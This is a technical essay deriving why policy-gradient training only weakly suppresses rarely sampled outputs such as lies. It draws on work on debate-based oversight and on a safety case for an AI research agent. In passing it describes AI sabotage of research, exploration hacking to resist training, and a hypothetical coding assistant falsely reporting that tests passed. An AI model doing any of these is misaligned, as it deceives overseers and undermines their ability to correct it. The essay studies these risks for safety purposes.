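# Why policy-gradient training pushes weakly against rarely sampled behavior

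## Background: training on sampled outputs, and the rare lie

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, the result receives a numerical grade called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make highly graded behavior more common. Developers apply it to large language models that have already learned to predict text, to make their answers more helpful or accurate. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits a family of algorithms called policy-gradient methods with making this practice popular.

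Policy-gradient methods train a model on outputs it has just produced. An answer that the model almost never gives is almost never graded, so training has few chances to make it rarer still. This is a problem for anyone who wants to argue that training has removed a behavior such as lying, or has pushed it below a stated rate. For most other purposes it hardly matters, because a mistake that appears once in ten thousand answers does little harm.

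### Policies, logits and rewards

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output, given an input. A language model is a policy whose input is a prompt and whose output is a completion. It generates the completion one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, but Lambert notes that many implementations treat the whole completion as a single action. That simpler view is enough for the basic argument.

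Behind each probability stands a logit, an unnormalized score that can be any real number. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{\theta(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\theta(a')}}$$

In a softmax policy, each output $a$ has a logit $\theta(a)$ and a probability $\pi(a)$. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three outputs give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same constant to all three logits doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits. Raising one logit lowers the probability of every other output, because the probabilities have to sum to one. No finite logit gives a probability of exactly zero, so training can make a lie arbitrarily rare but can't reduce its probability to zero.

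Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, study a tabular policy, which has a separate logit for every output in every situation. What such a policy learns about one output affects the others only through the normalization in the softmax. In a neural network, by contrast, all outputs share the same parameters. Mei and colleagues acknowledge that the tabular setting is limiting, but they use it because it has yielded the cleanest results. Their simplest case is a "bandit", a problem with a single situation, one choice and an immediate reward.

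The advantage of an output is its reward minus the policy's average reward on the same input. A reward of 0.8 is good if the policy averages 0.3 on that input, but poor if it averages 0.95. In practice the exact average is unknown, so the trainer subtracts a baseline, a reference value that usually estimates it. Lambert writes that the simplest baselines are the mean reward of the current batch or a moving average over recent batches.

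### The REINFORCE loop

Williams (1992) named the basic procedure REINFORCE in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. One round of REINFORCE on a language model goes as follows.

1. The trainer draws prompts from a dataset, and the policy generates completions at random, each with its current probability.
2. A grader assigns each completion a reward. The grader may be a person, a program that checks the answer, or a reward model, which is a second network trained to imitate human ratings.
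3. The trainer subtracts the baseline from each reward.
4. The algorithm changes every parameter of the policy by the product of three factors: the learning rate η, the reward minus the baseline, and what Williams called the eligibility. The eligibility is the derivative of the log-probability of the sampled output with respect to that parameter, so it points in the direction that makes the output more likely. A positive score therefore raises the output's probability and a negative score lowers it.
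5. The next round samples from the changed policy.

Lambert describes training runs of thousands or even millions of batches, each with its own updates. Later algorithms such as Proximal Policy Optimization and Group Relative Policy Optimization keep the same core and differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage and limit each update.

The update from a single round is noisy and can move the policy the wrong way, because the batch may hold unusual completions or the grader may err. Williams proved that, with a constant learning rate and a baseline that does not depend on which output the policy sampled, the expected update (the average over everything the policy could have sampled) equals the learning rate times the gradient of expected reward. This gradient, called the policy gradient, points in the direction in parameter space that raises expected reward fastest. The choice of baseline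 affects how much single updates vary around the average but does not change the average.

Rare outputs are a problem because the average is taken over the policy's own samples, so each output counts in proportion to how often the policy produces it. The gradient formula for softmax policies contains the output's probability as an explicit factor. Williams assumed a learner that explores through the randomness of its own behavior, but he mentioned systematic search as an alternative. A learner that went through its possible outputs one by one would encounter the rare ones as often as the common ones. A language model has too many possible completions to do this, and REINFORCE does not attempt it.

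### One input, two answers

The simplest case that shows the effect has one input and two possible outputs, an honest answer and a lie. The policy produces the lie with probability p and the honest answer with probability 1 − p. The honest answer earns Δ more reward than the lie, and we call Δ the reward gap. "Lie" is a label for the output and implies nothing about the model's internal process.

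Suppose the honest answer earns 1 and the lie earns 0, so that Δ = 1, and let p, the probability of the lie, be one in ten thousand. The policy's average reward is then 0.9999, so the honest answer has an advantage of 0.0001 and the lie has an advantage of −0.9999. A sampled lie therefore receives nearly the largest penalty the reward scale allows, but this penalty is rarely applied because the policy rarely samples the lie.

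By lying, the policy forgoes an average reward of pΔ, or 0.0001 in this case. Eliminating the lie would raise the average reward from 0.9999 to 1, a change too small to see on a plot of reward against training time. With only two outputs, the honest logit exceeds the lie's by ln((1 − p)/p), which is about 9.2 when p is one in ten thousand and about 13.8 when p is one in a million. Each further tenfold cut in p requires the gap to grow by about 2.3.

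A policy can also lie once in ten thousand answers by lying every time on one input in ten thousand and never on the others. On that input p equals 1, so the lie appears as soon as the trainer draws the input. In the running example, the lie is rare even on the right input, so repeating the prompt a hundred times will usually produce a hundred honest answers.

### Where the question comes from

The question matters in practice for scalable oversight, the problem of giving accurate feedback to AI systems whose work is too difficult or too voluminous for people to check directly. One proposal is debate, in which one system gives an answer, a second argues against it, and a human judge makes a decision based on the exchange, which sets the reward for both. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a large code change.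 The second system claims that a function returns a wrong value, the first defends it by tracing through the code, and the dispute narrows to which version of a library runs in production. The judge can settle that without understanding the rest of the program.

A debate game is meant to make honesty the strategy that earns the most reward. Earlier debate protocols had a known weakness: a dishonest debater could break an argument into so many hard pieces that both sides knew there was a flaw somewhere but neither could find it. In the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one player (the prover) splits the problem into subclaims, and the other (the estimator) only has to assign them probabilities. The prover earns reward by showing whether the estimator's probabilities are too high or too low, which it cannot reliably do if it can't locate the flaw either.

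Their main result for training concerns approximate equilibria, states of the game in which no player could gain more than a small amount α by changing its policy. When the prover moves first, it answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly in every such equilibrium, so the theorem permits a low but nonzero error rate. The theorem requires that some available strategy can answer nearly all the subclaims, that the conclusion does not depend on small changes in the subclaims' probabilities, and that α is small enough for the chosen ε.

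Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, build a larger argument on results of this kind. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use, and this one came out of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in May 2025. The system in question is an AI agent that does machine-learning research inside an AI company, and the main worry is that it sabotages the research, for instance with false results. Honesty, for the purposes of the sketch, means giving correct answers. A developer would have to defend four key claims:

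1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment, continued training keeps the error rate from drifting past a somewhat higher bound ε.
4. With an error rate of ε, the system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The claim about outcomes restricts the argument to low-stakes use, where any small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage. Buhl and colleagues imagine the agent in an offline datacentre. Developers send it a question, it works for perhaps twelve hours and returns a research paper, and the developers then reset the machines. Successful sabotage would need some minimum number of bad actions within one run. Suppose the agent takes a thousand actions per run and one in ten thousand is bad. If the bad actions are independent,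 about nine runs in ten contain none, and fewer than one in five thousand contain three or more. In a high-stakes setting, one bad action may be enough, so the same error rate is not reassuring, and Buhl and colleagues say their argument fails there. Even for low-stakes use, they do not consider it strong with current techniques.

Much of the weakness is in the claim that training reaches the equilibrium at all. They worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying strategies that would earn high reward and so keeps training from reinforcing them. They also say that gradient descent might stall, and that they have no good evidence against this. To show that training has converged, they would look for diminishing returns and check that the outputs seem reasonable. In the two-answer example, both signs would appear while the policy still lied with probability one in ten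 thousand. The reward curve would be flat, and a reader of a few hundred outputs would most likely see only honest ones. Such a policy even counts as an approximate equilibrium of its one-player game whenever α is at least pΔ.

### Sign and strength

An incentive against lying has a sign and a strength. The sign is right if honesty earns more reward than lying (Δ > 0). Most of the literature on debate is about designing the game and the grader to get the sign right. The strength is how far the incentive moves the policy, in one update or over many.

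Brown-Cohen and colleagues draw this distinction. An older, naive form of debate splits each claim into q subclaims over d rounds, and a critic who picks subclaims at random gives the honest side an edge of $1/q^d$. This edge has the right sign, but with ten subclaims and four rounds, the trainer should expect to run about ten thousand debates before one exposes the flaw, which they consider too slow for efficient training. Their protocol replaces q with a stability parameter ρ, which can be much smaller. For the claim that most studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do, they calculate ρ = 4. Ignoring constant factors, four rounds would then require 256 debates instead of ten thousand.

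In that calculation, the flaw is rarely discovered, and a lie that goes undetected is not penalized. The two-answer example leaves this problem out. Its grader detects every lie it is given, and Δ is as large as the reward scale permits. The only small quantity left is p, which is how often the policy produces a lie.

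## Why the expected update shrinks with the output's probability

Policy-gradient training pushes weakly against a rare lie because of the derivative of the softmax function, as a few lines of calculus show.

### The gradient on one logit

On a single input, the policy's expected reward J is the average of the rewards r(a), weighted by the probabilities:

$$J=\sum_{a'}\pi(a')\,r(a')$$

Differentiating the softmax function with respect to one logit θ(a) gives two cases:

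$$\frac{\partial \pi(a)}{\partial\theta(a)}=\pi(a)\,(1-\pi(a)),\qquad \frac{\partial \pi(a')}{\partial\theta(a)}=-\pi(a)\,\pi(a')\quad\text{for } a'\neq a$$

The output a gains probability, and every other output loses some in proportion to what it had. Both expressions contain π(a), so a small change to the logit of a rare output moves very little probability. Multiplying each change by the matching reward and adding up gives the gradient:

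$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta(a)}=\pi(a)\,r(a)-\pi(a)\sum_{a'}\pi(a')\,r(a')=\pi(a)\,\big(r(a)-J\big)$$

The expression in brackets is the advantage, so the expected push on a logit is the output's probability times its advantage. Mei and colleagues use this as the one-situation case of a more general lemma, which they credit to earlier work.

In the running example, the honest answer has an advantage of pΔ and the lie has an advantage of −(1 − p)Δ. Multiplying each by its probability gives

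$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_{\text{lie}}}=-p(1-p)\Delta,\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_{\text{honest}}}=+p(1-p)\Delta$$

The two pushes are equal and opposite, although one is a large negative advantage times a tiny probability and the other is a tiny positive advantage times a probability near one.

The factor p would remain however large the batch, because the derivation involves no samples. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) studies a version of the algorithm that receives the exact reward of every option in every round, and the factor is still there. Its example is matching pennies, a game in which the learner wins if its coin shows the same side as the opponent's. The opponent shows heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails from then on. By the time of the switch, the learner has made tails improbable, so the logit for tails climbs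 slowly even though the learner receives the exact reward for tails in every round. Hennes and colleagues then added a third option that always forfeits the round. With it, the learner's shortfall against the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the number of rounds. The shortfall stayed constant for Hedge, an algorithm that adds each option's reward to its logit without multiplying by the probability.

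A larger batch brings the update closer to the expected update, but the expected update still contains the output's probability p as a factor. A batch may also contain no samples of the output, which is a separate problem.

### From logits to probabilities

The change in p has a second factor of p, which comes from the softmax function that converts logits to probabilities. By the derivative above, raising the lie's logit by a small amount raises p by p(1 − p) times that amount. *ReCo* (2026), a proposal for keeping a model's reasoning varied, uses the same expression, which is the variance of a yes-or-no draw with probability p. It also points out that a very unlikely token is still unlikely after an update, so the update has little effect on what the model generates next.

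One expected update with learning rate η lowers the lie's logit by ηp(1 − p)Δ and raises the honest logit by the same amount, so the difference between them changes by twice that. Multiplying by p(1 − p) once more gives the change in the lie probability, for small steps:

$$p_{\text{new}}-p\;\approx\;-2\,\eta\,\Delta\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

If we measure training time by the sum of the learning rates, p falls at the rate 2Δp²(1 − p)². One factor of p comes from the gradient and the other from the conversion back to probabilities. The table gives the values for Δ = 1.

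| Lie probability p | Push on the lie's logit, p(1 − p) | Rate at which p falls, 2p²(1 − p)² | Rate as a share of p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.0162 | 16% |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.000196 | 2% |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.00000002 | 0.02% |

With a learning rate of 0.1, one expected update lowers the probability of a lie from 10% to about 9.84%, or from 0.01% to 0.0099998%. The second starting probability is 1,000 times smaller than the first, but its decrease is about 810,000 times smaller. The probability of a rare lie therefore falls more slowly than that of a common one even in proportion to its size, which is why eliminating the lie takes so long.

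The p² law can also be derived from the length of the gradient. When a policy follows the exact gradient, its expected reward rises at a rate equal to the gradient's squared length. In this example, the length is proportional to p(1 − p), so the reward rises at a rate proportional to p²(1 − p)². The policy can gain reward only by lying less, so p falls at a rate proportional to the same quantity, which is approximately p² when p is small.

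Hennes and colleagues give the general formula, for any number of outputs with advantages A:

$$\dot\pi(a)=\pi(a)\Big(\pi(a)A(a)-\sum_b \pi(b)^2A(b)\Big)$$

The dot stands for the rate of change over training time. Inserting the two advantages of the running example gives −2Δp²(1 − p)². In replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary game theory, a strategy's share changes at a rate equal to that share times the strategy's advantage. Under this model, the lie probability would fall at the rate p(1 − p)Δ, which has one factor of p where the policy gradient has two. A rare lie would therefore lose about the same fraction of its probability per unit of time as a moderately rare one. At p = 0.01%, the fall would be about 5,000 times faster than under the policy gradient.

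Hedge follows replicator dynamics when its steps are small, so it lacks the second factor. In its basic form, though, it needs to know the reward of every option in every round. These rewards are easy to know in matching pennies, but a trainer who can grade only the completions a language model produces doesn't have them.

### Which samples supply the push

The expected update averages over two kinds of sample, and their contributions to the lie's logit are very unequal. When the policy samples an output, the gradient of that output's log-probability is one minus its probability on its own logit, and minus the other output's probability on the other logit. Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, sets out these rules and notes that the changes always sum to zero, so an update redistributes probability without shifting all the logits together. With the policy's average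 reward as the baseline, and leaving out the learning rate, they give:

- A sampled lie changes the lie's logit by (1 − p) × (−(1 − p)Δ) = −(1 − p)²Δ. This happens with probability p, so it contributes −p(1 − p)²Δ on average.
- A sampled honest answer changes the lie's logit by −p × pΔ = −p²Δ. This happens with probability 1 − p, so it contributes −p²(1 − p)Δ on average.

The two contributions add up to −p(1 − p)Δ. Sampled lies supply a fraction 1 − p of this total, and honest samples supply the remaining p. Lies therefore supply 90% of the expected update at p = 10% and 99.99% at p = 0.01%. At the lower probability, each sampled lie lowers its own logit by almost one full Δ, while each honest sample lowers the lie's logit by about one hundred-millionth as much. The policy draws an average of 9,999 honest answers for every lie, but together they contribute about a ten-thousandth as much as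 that lie.

This split depends on the baseline. Suppose the honest answer gets a reward of 1, the lie gets 0, and the trainer subtracts no baseline. A sampled lie then changes nothing, so the whole push comes from honest samples. Each one raises the honest answer's logit and lowers the lie's by p. Honest samples occur with probability 1 − p, so the expected change in the lie's logit is again −p(1 − p). This agrees with Williams's result that the baseline leaves the expected update unchanged. The factor p appears because the lie is rarely sampled when the baseline is the average reward, and because each honest sample barely lowers an unlikely lie's logit when there is no baseline. Trainers usually subtract an estimate of the average reward, so the first explanation fits ordinary practice better.

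### Many honest answers and many lies

Most prompts allow more than two answers, because a true report can be worded in many ways and there are many different false ones. Suppose there are K honest answers, all equally likely and equally rewarded, and M lies, also equally likely, each with a reward lower by Δ. Let P be the total probability of lying. Each lie then has probability P/M, and each honest answer has probability (1 − P)/K.

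The advantages are the same as before, with P in place of p: −(1 − P)Δ for every lie and PΔ for every honest answer. Multiplying by the individual probabilities gives the push on each logit:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_{\text{lie}}}=-\frac{P(1-P)\Delta}{M},\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_{\text{honest}}}=+\frac{P(1-P)\Delta}{K}$$

All the lies start with the same logit and receive the same push, so they stay equal, and so do the honest answers. The odds of lying are

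$$\frac{P}{1-P}=\frac{M\,e^{\theta_{\text{lie}}}}{K\,e^{\theta_{\text{honest}}}}$$

Taking logarithms turns M/K into a constant, so only the difference between the two logits matters. That difference falls at the rate P(1 − P)Δ(1/K + 1/M). As in the two-answer case, a change in the difference changes P by P(1 − P) times as much. The result is

$$\dot P=-P^2(1-P)^2\,\Delta\left(\frac1K+\frac1M\right)$$

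When K = M = 1, the last bracket equals 2 and the expression reduces to the earlier formula. With a hundred honest answers and a hundred lies, the bracket equals 0.02, so training removes lies a hundred times more slowly at the same total P.

Variety among false wordings slows their elimination because a tabular policy learns about each output separately. A penalty for one false wording lowers that wording's logit and has no direct effect on the other 99. To halve the total probability of false wordings, training has to halve the probability of each one. Likewise, a reward for one true wording doesn't directly support the other true wordings.

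Variety on only one side slows the fall in lying much less than variety on both. With one honest answer and a hundred lies, the bracket equals 1.01, so the probability of lying still falls about half as fast as it does with one lie. The single honest answer receives the whole push toward honesty, and when its logit rises, normalization takes probability from all hundred lies. The speed depends mainly on whichever side has fewer answers. In a language model, similar wordings share parameters, so a penalty for one can carry over to the others, and the slowdown may be much smaller.

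When the outputs are not equally likely, summing the formula of Hennes and colleagues over all the lies gives the same expression, but with 1/K replaced by the collision probability of the honest answers and 1/M by that of the lies. A group's collision probability is the chance that two independent draws from it are the same output. Li uses this quantity for the policy as a whole. For M equally likely lies it is 1/M. If there are two lies and one is nine times as likely as the other, it is 0.82, compared with 0.5 if they were equally likely, so these two lies affect the expression almost as a single lie would.

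Even small differences in probability matter, because training changes them. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a model that chooses among several fixed behaviors with softmax weights. As with single outputs, the gradient for each behavior is its weight times its reward relative to the average. The paper proves that under continuous, exact gradient ascent, the weight of every behavior with less than the highest reward tends to zero, and that among behaviors sharing the highest reward, the one that starts out more likely keeps growing relative to the others. Applied to honest answers, this means that one wording gradually takes over, so the effective K shrinks and elimination speeds up. Among equally bad lies, training pushes the more common lie down more strongly, so their probabilities drift toward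 equality.

Barzdukas and colleagues also tested the idea on real language models. They fine-tuned the small model Gemma 3 1B to answer as either of two named characters with about equal probability. One character solved questions carrying a given label, and the other refused them. Reinforcement learning on questions with that label brought the probability of the helpful character close to 1 in all five runs. The experiment supports the direction of the effect but is a poor test of its strength, because neither character started out rare. Both began with a probability of about one half, where p(1 − p) is largest.

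### Lies that are common in a rare situation

So far there has been only one input. For a policy that meets many situations s, the full lemma in Mei and colleagues has a third factor:

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial\theta(s,a)}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;d(s)\;\pi(a\mid s)\;A(s,a)$$

V is the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor γ sets how much less. For a single answer to a single prompt, γ is zero, so the first fraction equals one. The new factor d(s) is the share of time the policy spends in situation s during training.

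Suppose a coding assistant's test program crashes on one training prompt in ten thousand (d = 0.0001), leaving it no results to report, and half the time the assistant then claims that the tests passed (p = 0.5). With Δ = 1, the expected push on the lie's logit is only 0.0001 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.000025, because training so seldom reaches this situation. Per unit of learning rate, the lie's probability falls by 0.0025% of its current value. If a policy instead faced one common prompt and lied on it with the same overall frequency, once in 20,000 answers, the lie's probability would fall by about 0.01%. The two rates are similar because the relative rate depends on the product of d and p, which is the same in both cases.

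The two kinds of rarity have different remedies. The trainer chooses the prompts, so it can include the one with the crashed test program a hundred times as often, which makes the push a hundred times stronger. But if the policy lies once in 20,000 answers to every prompt, changing the prompts doesn't help. The trainer also doesn't fully control d when a task takes several steps. Suppose an agent lies about a deleted file only after deleting one, which it does in one of every hundred runs. Then d includes a factor of 1/100 that is determined by the policy's own behavior.

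A policy that almost always lies in the rare situation is harder to correct than one that lies half the time. At p = 0.9999, the product p(1 − p) is as small as at p = 0.0001, because the policy almost never produces the honest answer. Mei and colleagues give an example with three outputs, where the best has a reward of 5 and the others have a reward of 4. If the best output has a probability of 0.0001, the policy could gain almost a full point of reward by switching to it, but the gradient has a length of at most 0.00015.

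If training never includes a situation, d is zero for it, and Mei and colleagues show that the gradient on that situation's logits is then exactly zero, whatever the policy does there. Training can therefore settle on a policy that is not optimal. To prove convergence to the best policy, they have to assume that training can start in every situation.

### The objection from low-probability tokens

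*Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports an apparently opposite effect. In the paper's experiments, rare tokens dominate training because their gradients are much larger than those of common tokens.

Researchers trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, with Group Relative Policy Optimization on puzzles about an island where each inhabitant either always lies or always tells the truth. They sorted the sampled tokens into four groups by probability and measured the gradient from each group over ten random batches. Low-probability tokens produced by far the largest gradients. When the researchers updated the model only on tokens with a probability below 0.25, the probabilities of all tokens changed in nearly the same pattern as under a full update. The probabilities of tokens above 0.75 changed more in this run,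 which excluded those tokens, than in a run that used only them. Of the tokens above 0.75 that training should have made more likely, slightly fewer than half became more likely.

Yang and colleagues prove that, for one sampled token with probability π, the size of the gradient at any layer lies between two multiples of 1 − π, provided that no layer stretches or shrinks its input without limit. The gradient is therefore close to zero for a token the model was nearly certain to produce and large for an unlikely one. Their two remedies reduce the influence of rare tokens, and together they improved a smaller model's results on the puzzles by 46.2%. Gains on mathematics problems averaged only about one percentage point.

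All these measurements concern tokens that the model has already sampled. The expected update also depends on how often it samples them. In the two-answer example, both quantities are easy to compute, again with Δ = 1:

| Lie probability p | Change in the lie's logit from one sampled lie, (1 − p)² | Lies in 10,000 samples | Expected push from sampled lies, p(1 − p)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 1,000 | 0.081 |
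| 1% | 0.98 | 100 | 0.0098 |
| 0.01% | 0.9998 | 1 | 0.0001 |

The size of one correction grows as the lie becomes rarer, as Yang and colleagues' result implies, but it levels off just below 1. Between the first row and the last, it rises by less than a quarter, while the number of corrections falls by a factor of a thousand. In Li's formula, the length of the whole logit update is also limited. It can't exceed √2 times the learning rate times the size of the advantage, and it approaches that limit when the policy samples a very rare output while another is nearly certain. Li presents this as a way of learning quickly from surprising experiences, but it applies only to surprising outputs that the policy actually samples.

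Rare tokens can together dominate a batch. A thousand different tokens, each with a probability of one in ten thousand, make up a tenth of all samples. The group that Yang and colleagues measured also included every token with a probability of up to one quarter. Their finding is about unlikely tokens as a class, which is well represented in any large batch, although one particular lie within that class still turns up only once in ten thousand draws.

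The upper limit in the paper's proof supports the argument about expected updates. If one sampled token can contribute no more to the gradient than a fixed multiple of its advantage, its average contribution over many batches can't exceed its probability times that amount. Group normalization complicates this by rescaling the advantages, but the limit on the rest of the gradient still holds. The paper's remedies would slightly weaken the push on a rare lie. One of them, at the setting used for the puzzles, multiplies the advantage of a very rare token by about 0.7 and leaves that of a near-certain token almost unchanged.

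A follow-up, *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026), found that rare tokens dominate when the trainer reuses each batch for only a few updates. With many updates per batch, common tokens dominate because clipping (a rule that discards contributions once a token's probability has moved too far) removes so many of the rare ones. This analysis also starts from tokens that the model has sampled, so the effect it describes doesn't change how often a given lie appears.

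Outside the tabular setting, *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) finds the same dependence for whole responses that a program marks as right or wrong. For REINFORCE-type updates, the gradient is proportional to the success rate times the failure rate, multiplied by the difference between the average direction in parameter space that makes successful responses more likely and the average direction that makes failed ones more likely. If lies are the only failures and occur with probability p, the product of the two rates is p(1 − p). The difference between the directions depends partly on what honest answers and lies have in common inside the network, but it would have to grow as fast as p shrinks to keep the gradient from weakening.

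## How long elimination takes: the convergence results

### Solving the rate equation

In the two-answer example, the probability of lying falls at a rate proportional to its own square. While p is small, the factor (1 − p)² is close to one and we can leave it out. If t counts updates, each with learning rate η, then

$$\dot p\approx-2\eta\Delta\,p^2$$

This is easiest to solve for 1/p, the average number of answers per lie. The rate of change of 1/p is −ṗ/p², which equals the constant 2ηΔ. A policy that starts at p₀ therefore follows

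$$\frac{1}{p(t)}\approx\frac{1}{p_0}+2\eta\Delta t,\qquad p(t)\approx\frac{1}{1/p_0+2\eta\Delta t}$$

With η = Δ = 1, each update raises the average number of answers per lie by two. A policy that lies once in 100 answers needs about 450 updates to reach once in 1,000, because that average has to rise by 900. Reaching once in 10,000 takes about 4,500 more.

| Fall in lie probability | Updates needed | Gain in average reward |
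|---|---|---|
| 10% to 1% | 45 | 0.09 |
| 1% to 0.1% | 450 | 0.009 |
| 0.1% to 0.01% | 4,500 | 0.0009 |
| 0.01% to 0.001% | 45,000 | 0.00009 |

The approximation is slightly low while lies are still common. The full equation gives 47 updates for the first row.

These figures assume that every update equals the expected update. The learning rate multiplies changes in the logits directly, so it is not comparable with learning rates for neural networks. Cutting either η or Δ to 0.1 multiplies the number of updates by ten. If the prompt is one of a thousand equally common prompts, a tabular policy needs a thousand times as many updates.

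After many updates, the starting rate hardly matters. A policy that began by lying in 10% of its answers and one that began at 1% both lie about once in 10,000 answers after 5,000 updates, and their rates differ by about 1%. By then 2ηΔt is much larger than 1/p₀, so p is close to 1/(2ηΔt), and halving it again requires doubling the total number of updates.

### The bounds of Mei and colleagues

The same 1/t pattern holds for any finite number of outputs, as Mei and colleagues prove for a tabular softmax policy that follows the exact gradient. In their simplest theorems, there is one situation, the rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a single output has the highest reward. They measure progress by the reward shortfall δ, which is the highest reward minus the policy's average reward. With a learning rate of 2/5, the shortfall after t updates satisfies

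$$\delta_t\le\frac{5}{c^2\,t}$$

where c is the lowest probability that the best output has at any time during training. (The theorem as printed has 1 in place of 5, but the lemma behind it gives 5.) If all K outputs start out equally likely, c is at least 1/K and the bound becomes 5K²/t.

A second theorem limits how fast the shortfall can shrink. For learning rates up to 1 and large enough t,

$$\delta_t\ge\frac{\Delta^2}{6\,t}$$

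where Δ is the gap between the best reward and the second best. In the two-answer example the shortfall is pΔ, so p has to be at least Δ/(6t). With Δ = 1, a lie probability below one in a million takes at least 167,000 updates according to this bound, and about 500,000 according to the rate equation with η = 1.

With η = 0.4, Δ = 1 and a policy that starts at 1%, the solution of the rate equation above gives 0.012% after 10,000 updates. This lies between the lower bound of 0.0017% and the upper bound of 0.051%.

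The proof of the upper bound has three steps.

1. The average reward, as a function of the logits, has limited curvature. With a learning rate of 2/5, each update therefore raises it by at least one fifth of the gradient's squared length.
2. One component of the gradient is the push on the best output's logit, which equals that output's probability times its advantage. The advantage of the best output is exactly the shortfall, so the gradient has a length of at least cδ. Each update then removes at least c²δ²/5 from the shortfall, and 1/δ rises by at least c²/5. After t updates, 1/δ is at least c²t/5.
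3. The argument would fail if c were zero, so the best output's probability must not shrink toward zero during training. An earlier result says that this probability eventually approaches one. Mei and colleagues add that from some finite time onward it can only rise. Its lowest value therefore occurs in a finite initial stretch, and a softmax policy never gives any output a probability of exactly zero.

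For the lower bound, they show that the gradient must be short when the shortfall δ is small. Every inferior output earns at least Δ less reward than the best one, so the inferior outputs have a total probability of at most δ/Δ, and the gradient has a length of at most √2δ/Δ. One update therefore reduces the shortfall by at most 9δ²/(2Δ²). Late in training, 1/δ rises by at most 5/Δ² per update. The theorem uses 6 instead of 5 to allow for the starting value.

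In many optimization problems, the surface near the optimum is shaped like the top of a smooth hill. The slope is proportional to the square root of the remaining height, so gradient ascent closes the gap exponentially. On the softmax surface, the slope is proportional to the remaining height, which is much smaller when little height remains. This surface has no peak, because a policy that never lies would need an infinite difference between its logits.

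The lower bound is loose when the reward gap Δ is small. The rate equation gives a long-run lie probability of p ≈ 1/(2ηΔt), which grows as Δ shrinks, while the bound, Δ/(6t), falls. At η = 1 and Δ = 0.1, the actual lie probability is about 300 times the bound. Mei and colleagues acknowledge that the constants in their two bounds are far apart and leave the problem open.

Increasing the learning rate shortens training but keeps the 1/t pattern. In *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods*, Liu, Li and Wei (2024) prove upper and lower bounds of this form for every constant learning rate. They also propose an adaptive learning rate that makes the shortfall shrink exponentially. In the two-answer example, such a rate would have to grow roughly in proportion to 1/p, making it a hundred times higher when p is 0.01% than when p is 1%.

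In practice, trainers have to estimate the gradient from samples. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) cites a 2024 proof by Mei and others that a tabular policy trained on such estimates still converges to the best output with any constant learning rate. The 2025 paper extends this result to policies that compute logits as weighted sums of given features, provided that the features meet certain conditions. It also proves that the shortfall, averaged over the first T updates, eventually shrinks at least as fast as a constant times ln(T)/T. A shortfall proportional to 1/t at update t would give an average that shrinks at this rate, since 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T is about ln T. Sampling noise therefore doesn't prevent eventual convergence, but trainers can't determine from these theorems how long it takes.

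### Rare good outputs are a different problem

Some of the most striking results about slow policy gradients concern a good output that the policy rarely produces. This problem differs from removing a rare lie in the size of the constant c. If a policy already answers honestly 99% of the time, c is at least 0.99 and hardly affects the upper bound. If the best output has a probability of 1%, c is at most 0.01 and the bound is at least 50,000/t. The bound is then uninformative for the first 50,000 updates, because the shortfall can never exceed 1.

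Mei and colleagues illustrate this with three outputs that have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. In both runs, the policy initially chooses the worst output 94% of the time. In the first run, the best output starts at 5% and the second best at 1%, and the policy is close to optimal after 100 updates. In the second run, these two probabilities are swapped, and the policy needs more than 7,000 updates to move away from the second-best output.

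The difference arises because each logit's gradient is multiplied by the probability of its output. At the bad starting point, the average reward is about 0.15, so both better outputs have large advantages. But the second-best output is five times as likely as the best one, so its logit is pushed up more than four times as hard. It soon has most of the probability, and the average reward climbs toward 0.9. The best output then has an advantage of only about 0.1 and is still rare. Its probability even falls at first, because the second-best output gains so much faster.

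In the two-answer example, reducing a dominant behavior to 50% takes as long as eliminating it from there. The full rate equation stays the same when p and 1 − p are swapped, so a policy that lies 99.99% of the time needs about 5,000 updates to reach 50% and about 5,000 more to reach 0.01%. Going from 90% to 10% takes only about 13 of those updates. For most of the first half of the run, average reward is below its maximum by nearly the whole reward gap, while for most of the second half it is close to the maximum. A trainer who knows what reward to expect would therefore notice the first delay but could easily miss the second.

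With many steps, discovery can take far longer. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, construct a task with a set of situations S and at most three actions in each. The policy starts with equal probabilities for all actions, training starts in every situation equally often, and the gradient is exact. Even so, the number of updates needed to bring the average shortfall down to 0.07 is at least

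$$\frac{C_1}{\eta}\,|S|^{\,2^{\,C_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

for some positive constants C₁ and C₂, where γ is the discount factor. The theorem applies to long tasks (γ above 0.96, or roughly 25 steps and more) with many situations and a small learning rate.

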